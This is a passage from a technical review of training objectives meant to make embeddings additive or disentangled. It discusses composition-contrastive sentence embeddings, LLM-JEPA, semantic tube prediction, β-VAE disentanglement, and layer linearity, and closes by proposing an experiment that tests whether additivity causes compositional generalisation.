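In a further experiment, Abramov changed the embeddings by adding copies of training images with false labels that shared a colour or shape with the true one, such as a red triangle labelled "red-rectangle". None of the false labels named a missing combination. As a control, another network received the same number of random false labels. Abramov then froze each network and retrained its classifier as before.

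| Labels used to train the embeddings | Red circle, yellow triangle | Green circle, blue triangle |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 41% |
| With related false labels | 91% | 61% |
| With random false labels | 61% | 43% |

This is good evidence that a change in training can produce embeddings that generalise better, but weaker evidence that additivity was the reason. Abramov measured accuracy on unseen combinations but examined the geometry only in two-dimensional plots. Unlike ordinary labels, the related labels also indicated which classes share a part.

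### Training a sentence to match its halves

The most direct training for additivity in text comes from Chanchani and Huang (2023), in *Composition-contrastive Learning for Sentence Embeddings*. They started from SimCSE, a contrastive method that encodes the same sentence twice, with different parts of the network randomly switched off, and trains the two vectors to match. Chanchani and Huang replaced one of the copies. They cut the sentence in the middle, encoded the halves separately and averaged the results. "A man is lifting weights in a garage" might become "A man is lifting" and "weights in a garage". The loss for one sentence is

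L = −log [exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, zⱼ⁺)/τ)]

where z is the embedding of the whole sentence, z⁺ = ½(z′ + z″) is the average of its halves, and j runs over all the sentences in the batch. The loss is small when a sentence is closer to the average of its own halves than to the averages for other sentences.

They tested the encoders on seven datasets of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. The scores are average rank correlations, multiplied by 100.

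| Model | SimCSE | With composition |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, base | 76.25 | 78.18 |
| BERT, large | 78.41 | 79.67 |
| RoBERTa, base | 76.57 | 77.88 |
| RoBERTa, large | 78.90 | 78.67 |

The result for large BERT also depends on extra training phrases taken from the same sentences. For RoBERTa, joining the first half of one vector's coordinates to the last half of the other's worked slightly better than averaging. This is still a linear rule of the form Au + Bv, but unlike averaging, it treats the two phrases differently.

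The improvement may not come from additivity. In SimCSE, the two copies of a sentence have the same length, so a model can match them partly by length. Splitting one copy into halves removes this shortcut, and Chanchani and Huang's plots show that embeddings cluster less by length after their training. They did not measure additive composition or performance on unseen combinations, and an encoder can match similarity ratings better without improving at either. The study therefore shows that an additive loss can help an encoder, but not that it makes the encoder generalise compositionally.

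Dividing the sentences into more than two parts did not help. With BERT, the validation score fell from 83.97 with two parts to about 83.5 with three or four, though the test sentences were mostly short.

### Predicting one text's embedding from another's

Other losses reward a simple relation between two texts with the same content. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, adapted an approach from computer vision called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, in which a model predicts the embedding of one view of something from the embedding of another. Their views were pairs such as a description in English and the matching regular expression (a pattern for searching text). The full loss is

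L = L(next token) + λ[1 − cos(Pred(Enc(text)), Enc(code))]

Enc is the final-layer vector at the last token, and an attention mask stops each view from using the other. Pred appends k special tokens to the text and takes the vector at the last of them, or leaves the text's vector unchanged if k is 0. The extra term rewards a description's vector for pointing towards the vector of its own code, but it does not involve the embeddings of words or phrases within either one.

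Fine-tuning a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave these accuracies:

| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | LLM-JEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions (NL-RX-SYNTH) | 57.3% | 71.5% |
| Regular expressions (NL-RX-TURK) | 22.5% | 30.9% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 32.4% | 36.4% |
| Database queries (Spider) | 47.5% | 50.6% |
| Factual questions (NQ-Open) | 20.1% | 21.6% |
| Choosing a continuation (HellaSwag) | 69.4% | 70.5% |

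LLM-JEPA also raised accuracy on NL-RX-SYNTH from 12% to 25% for OpenELM and from 34% to 43% for Gemma 2, but only from 87.1% to 87.5% for OLMo 2. Huang and colleagues reported LLM-JEPA's best result from a grid of values for λ and k, but tuned only the learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning. This gave LLM-JEPA more chances to score well, so the smallest gains are less certain than the large ones.

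Huang and colleagues also argue that the map from text to code becomes almost linear. They found the matrix X that minimises ‖Enc(text)X − Enc(code)‖. The remaining error was 3,953 before fine-tuning, 3,035 after ordinary fine-tuning and about 4 after LLM-JEPA.

The very large drop in error does not establish a linear relation, because the error also depends on how widely the code vectors are spread. If they all moved close to one point, a matrix could predict them with little error while ignoring the content of the text. Next-token training might not prevent this, because the vector at the end of a regular expression is mainly used to predict that the sequence is over, which is the same for every expression. Comparing R² on new pairs with R² on shuffled pairs would show whether the relation is linear or the vectors are just close together.

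This check is more important because accuracy fell to 34%, far below ordinary fine-tuning, when they replaced the cosine term with a contrastive one, which penalises crowding. They tried only one temperature, so a better setting might have closed the gap.

Even an exactly linear map between views would not imply additive embeddings. If "blue cube" is at (9, 5) in both the description and code embeddings, and the other three items stay at their original positions, the identity matrix maps one view to the other, but neither view is additive. Huang and colleagues measured the relation between views and ordinary test accuracy, but did not hold out combinations of familiar parts.

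Pu, Fan and Lian (2026) point out in *ER-JEPA* that strong alignment between views does not guarantee accurate predictions. Their version of LLM-JEPA reuses stored pairs from earlier in training alongside the current ones, and it outperformed the original on regular expressions, school mathematics, database queries and factual questions.

### Straightening the path through a sentence

LLM-JEPA needs data that come in pairs. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, removed this requirement with a loss on the hidden states within one text. They picked three random positions s < r < t and added

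λ[1 − cos(hₜ − hᵣ, hᵣ − hₛ)]

The term is 0 when the hidden states move in a straight line from s through r to t. A Llama model fine-tuned with this term on one sixteenth of NL-RX-SYNTH was as accurate as one fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the whole dataset. Both kinds of training made more passes through the smaller datasets to compensate for their size.

The loss is 1.5 for three unrelated vectors of equal length, because both differences contain hᵣ with opposite signs, and 1 for a path of unrelated steps. Ordinary fine-tuning gave about 1.4, close to the value for unrelated vectors, and a strong version of the new loss lowered this to 0.6. The paths became much straighter, but a loss of 0.6 still corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees between successive steps.

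A straight path can also conflict with additive composition. If the hidden state were an exact running sum of word vectors, each new word would move it in the direction of that word's vector, so the path would be straight only if all the vectors pointed the same way. The study measured straightness and task accuracy, but it did not test unseen combinations.

### Giving each attribute its own coordinates

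Disentanglement is a stricter goal than separability. In a perfectly disentangled space, each attribute controls only its own coordinates. The embeddings therefore factorise, and the offsets for different attributes are at right angles. Uselis and colleagues derived this same geometry from their requirements for compositional generalisation.

Most of the experiments use variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short vector and reconstruct the image from it. A common version, the β-VAE, minimises

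L = reconstruction error + β KL(q(z | x) ‖ N(0, I))

where q(z | x) is the range of vectors the encoder allows for image x, and N(0, I) is a normal distribution with independent coordinates. Increasing β rewards vectors that carry little information and whose coordinates vary independently. A related model, FactorVAE, penalises dependence between the coordinates directly:

γ KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ))

Here q(z) is the distribution of vectors over all images, and q(zⱼ) is the distribution of coordinate j. This term is zero when the coordinates are independent.

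Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, trained such models on images with five or six attributes and tested them on two kinds of combination left out of training. In the easier test, they left out one narrow combination of all the attributes, such as small ellipses at certain angles in one corner, and all the models could reconstruct the missing images. In the harder test, they left out every image with a square in the right half. The models had seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but none could reconstruct a square on the right. The more disentangled models drew another shape in the correct place, and the others drew a blob.

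Montero and colleagues measured both linear structure and performance on unseen combinations, and found that the degree of disentanglement did not affect that performance. They then removed the encoder and gave the decoder the true attribute values. The decoder still failed the harder test, even though its input was perfectly disentangled.

The result does not contradict the guarantee for orthogonal factors, which applies to linear probes. A decoder has to turn "square" and "right" into pixels, which is a highly non-linear task. Good geometry in the embedding does not determine what a non-linear network will do with a combination it has never received.

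*Lost in Latent Space* (2022), a follow-up by Montero, Bowers and colleagues, found that encoders also fail to generalise to unseen combinations of attributes. Training models to transfer one attribute from one image to another produced highly disentangled vectors for familiar combinations, but the encoders often put unseen combinations in the wrong part of the latent space, overlapping with familiar ones. A loss can therefore lead a model to factorise the training combinations almost perfectly without that factorisation extending to new ones.

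Later findings are mixed. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes studies that found no necessary relation between disentanglement and generalisation, and others that found benefits in specific settings. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) tested Slot Attention, which gives each object its own vector. After training on a new dataset, the model could reconstruct even novel shapes.

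Variety in the training data may matter more than training the model to disentangle. In *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026), a model had to learn embeddings for some variables without a direct training signal, using only their relations to other variables. It succeeded when there were enough variables, but with too few it learned only the directly trained embeddings.

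### Better scores from less linear layers

One well-known result seems to count against linear training altogether. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a single matrix could predict the vectors after a layer from the vectors before it. Their score is

1 − min over A of ‖XA − Y‖²

where X and Y hold the vectors before and after the layer, centred and scaled so that each set has a total squared length of 1. This is the R² of the best linear prediction. In autoregressive models including GPT, Llama, OPT and BLOOM, it was about 0.99.

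The residual stream explains much of this linearity. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each layer's update is short compared with the vector already there. If the update accounts for 1% of the variance of the new vectors and is completely unpredictable from the old ones, copying the old vectors still gives a linearity score of 0.99, because only 1% of the variance is left unexplained. The update alone would score 0. When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the old vectors and scored only the updates, linearity dropped substantially.

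They then pretrained small models with the architecture of Mistral, adding a term that pulls the vectors of successive layers together:

λ Σᵢ [1 − cos(hᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)]

The mean score on a set of tasks mostly from SuperGLUE, a collection of language understanding tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1 for a model with 650 million parameters and from 41.1 to 42.8 for one with 150 million. GPT-4 also rated the models' stories higher. Penalising the squared distance between layers worked less well: the smaller model scored 41.6 and 40.6 at two penalty strengths.

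The regularisation term made the embeddings of adjacent layers more similar, but it also made the updates between them less linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the models compensated for the smaller changes between layers with more non-linear processing. An update can become smaller and also harder to predict with a matrix.

The average gains are less certain than they appear. A third of the larger model's gain came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 48.5% to 57.5% and random guessing would score about 50%. The averages also count two tasks twice, because they include two measures for each. Razzhigaev and colleagues do not report how much the results varied between training runs.

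Better performance did not always come with less linear updates. Fine-tuning made the updates more linear in all seven models tested, on all four tasks. Yang, Saxe and Latham's later experiments are also evidence against such a link, since removing non-linear steps helped probes generalise.

Linearity between layers is different from additivity within a layer. Suppose an early layer puts "blue cube" at (9, 5) and the other three items at their original positions. A non-linear layer can restore the parallelogram by moving "blue cube" back to (5, 4) and leaving the others alone, but an invertible linear layer cannot. Less linear layers can therefore produce more additive embeddings. Razzhigaev and colleagues measured layer linearity and task scores, but not factorisation or accuracy on unseen combinations, so their result does not refute the case for training for additivity.

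### What the losses can cost

Averaging most clearly loses information about word order. With Chanchani and Huang's method, "the storm hit, the power failed" and "the power failed, the storm hit" have the same target, although the order suggests different causes. The more closely a model meets that target, the less it can distinguish the two sentences. This may be why InterSent was much worse at fusing sentences when trained with plain addition than with a small neural network. Giving each position its own matrix would avoid the problem but require more parameters.

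Plain addition also misses idiomatic meanings and shifts in a word's sense. Nagar and colleagues give the example of "Red Cross", which usually means an organisation. An additive loss would pull its embedding back towards red things and crosses. The problem can also affect ordinary phrases. "Chocolate" is a material in "chocolate ball" but a colour in "chocolate labrador", so no single contribution from the word fits both.

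Matching single points can erase alternatives for a more general reason. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, studied models that predict the embedding of a hidden span of text with squared error and have no next-token loss. If several completions are possible, the best prediction is their average:

ẑ = Σₛ p(s | context) h(s)

where h(s) is the embedding with completion s in place. If "red" and "blue" are equally likely and have the embeddings (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the best prediction is (0, 0), which represents neither. The model can reduce its error further by giving different completions similar embeddings. In Dinh and Vo's experiments, a text model trained this way became unstable and its embeddings crowded together, with the same pattern in five separate samples of the data. A matched image model did not collapse.

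LLM-JEPA keeps the next-token loss, which protects it from complete collapse, but it may show a milder form of the problem. Some regular expressions in NL-RX-SYNTH end with one wildcard and others with two. The endings are equivalent in function, and the single wildcard is 35 times as common in training. Huang and colleagues' 2026 paper reports these accuracies:

| Ending | Ordinary fine-tuning | LLM-JEPA | Straightened path |
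|---|---|---|---|
| One wildcard | 29.9% | 68.9% | 88.5% |
| Two wildcards | 28.0% | 32.0% | 68.0% |

LLM-JEPA improved the common form far more than the rare one. The straightening loss improved both, so constraining the geometry does not inevitably lead to losing rare variants.

Orthogonality also limits how many concepts can have their own direction. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 directions that are all at right angles to one another, and language has many more concepts than that. Strong pressure for disentanglement also reduced detail in the images from Montero and colleagues' models, which often drew small ellipses as circles when β was set to 12.

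LLM-JEPA's remaining drawback is that it roughly doubles training compute, because the views need another pass through the network. Applying the extra loss term to only a quarter of the batches reduces this to about 1.25 times the ordinary amount. With the same total compute, this version reached 73% on NL-RX-SYNTH, compared with 64% when every batch included the term.

### A trial of the causal claim

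A convincing trial would change how additive text embeddings are and check whether accuracy on unseen combinations also changes. The experimenter could build 10,000 phrases such as "small red metal ball" from ten sizes, ten colours, ten materials and ten objects, and fine-tune an open text encoder on 2,000 of them. The unseen phrases should include both scattered combinations and entire groups, such as every phrase containing "red" and "metal", because Montero and colleagues' models passed the easier test on scattered combinations but failed when entire groups were missing from training.

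The loss should target the parallelogram directly. For two values of each of two attributes, with everything else in the phrase held fixed, it could be

L = |z(a, b) − z(a′, b) − z(a, b′) + z(a′, b′)|² / V

where V is the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean. Dividing by V stops the model from reducing the loss by shrinking every vector. In the original grid of colours and objects, the numerator is 0. With "blue cube" at (9, 5), the difference is (4, 1) and the numerator is 17.

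Comparing five versions of the encoder would distinguish between the possible explanations. All five would keep the same contrastive objective and number of training steps.

| Extra term | What the version controls for |
|---|---|
| None | further training |
| Parallelogram loss | (the treatment) |
| Parallelogram loss with phrases randomly reassigned to grid positions | the effect of any geometric constraint |
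| A linear classifier for each attribute | separability without additivity |
| A penalty on uneven variance | reduced crowding |

The experimenter would train each version from at least five random starting points and at several strengths of the extra loss term. Before looking at accuracy, they should check that additivity rose on the unseen phrases. If it rose only on the training phrases, as seems to have happened in *Lost in Latent Space*, the loss failed to create the structure, and the trial provides little evidence about the structure's benefits.

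Linear probes trained on the 2,000 familiar phrases would then predict the attributes of the unseen ones. If additivity helps, the parallelogram version should be more accurate than the other four on unseen phrases and about as accurate on familiar ones, and its advantage should grow with additivity. The same test should be run with a small non-linear network, since a benefit for linear probes may not carry over to the layers of a language model. Tests on idioms, reversed phrases and pairs such as "a red cube and a blue ball" would show what the encoder lost by becoming more additive.

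A final step would disrupt the additivity and check whether the improvement disappears. The experimenter would freeze the most additive encoder and add one fixed vector to the embedding of every phrase that is both red and metal, chosen to break the parallelograms but keep every attribute linearly separable. The embeddings would carry the same information as before, and the probes' training data would not change, because no training phrase is both red and metal. If accuracy on the unseen phrases fell to that of the encoder trained without the extra loss term, additivity would be the likely cause of the improvement. If accuracy barely changed, the loss must have helped in some other way.
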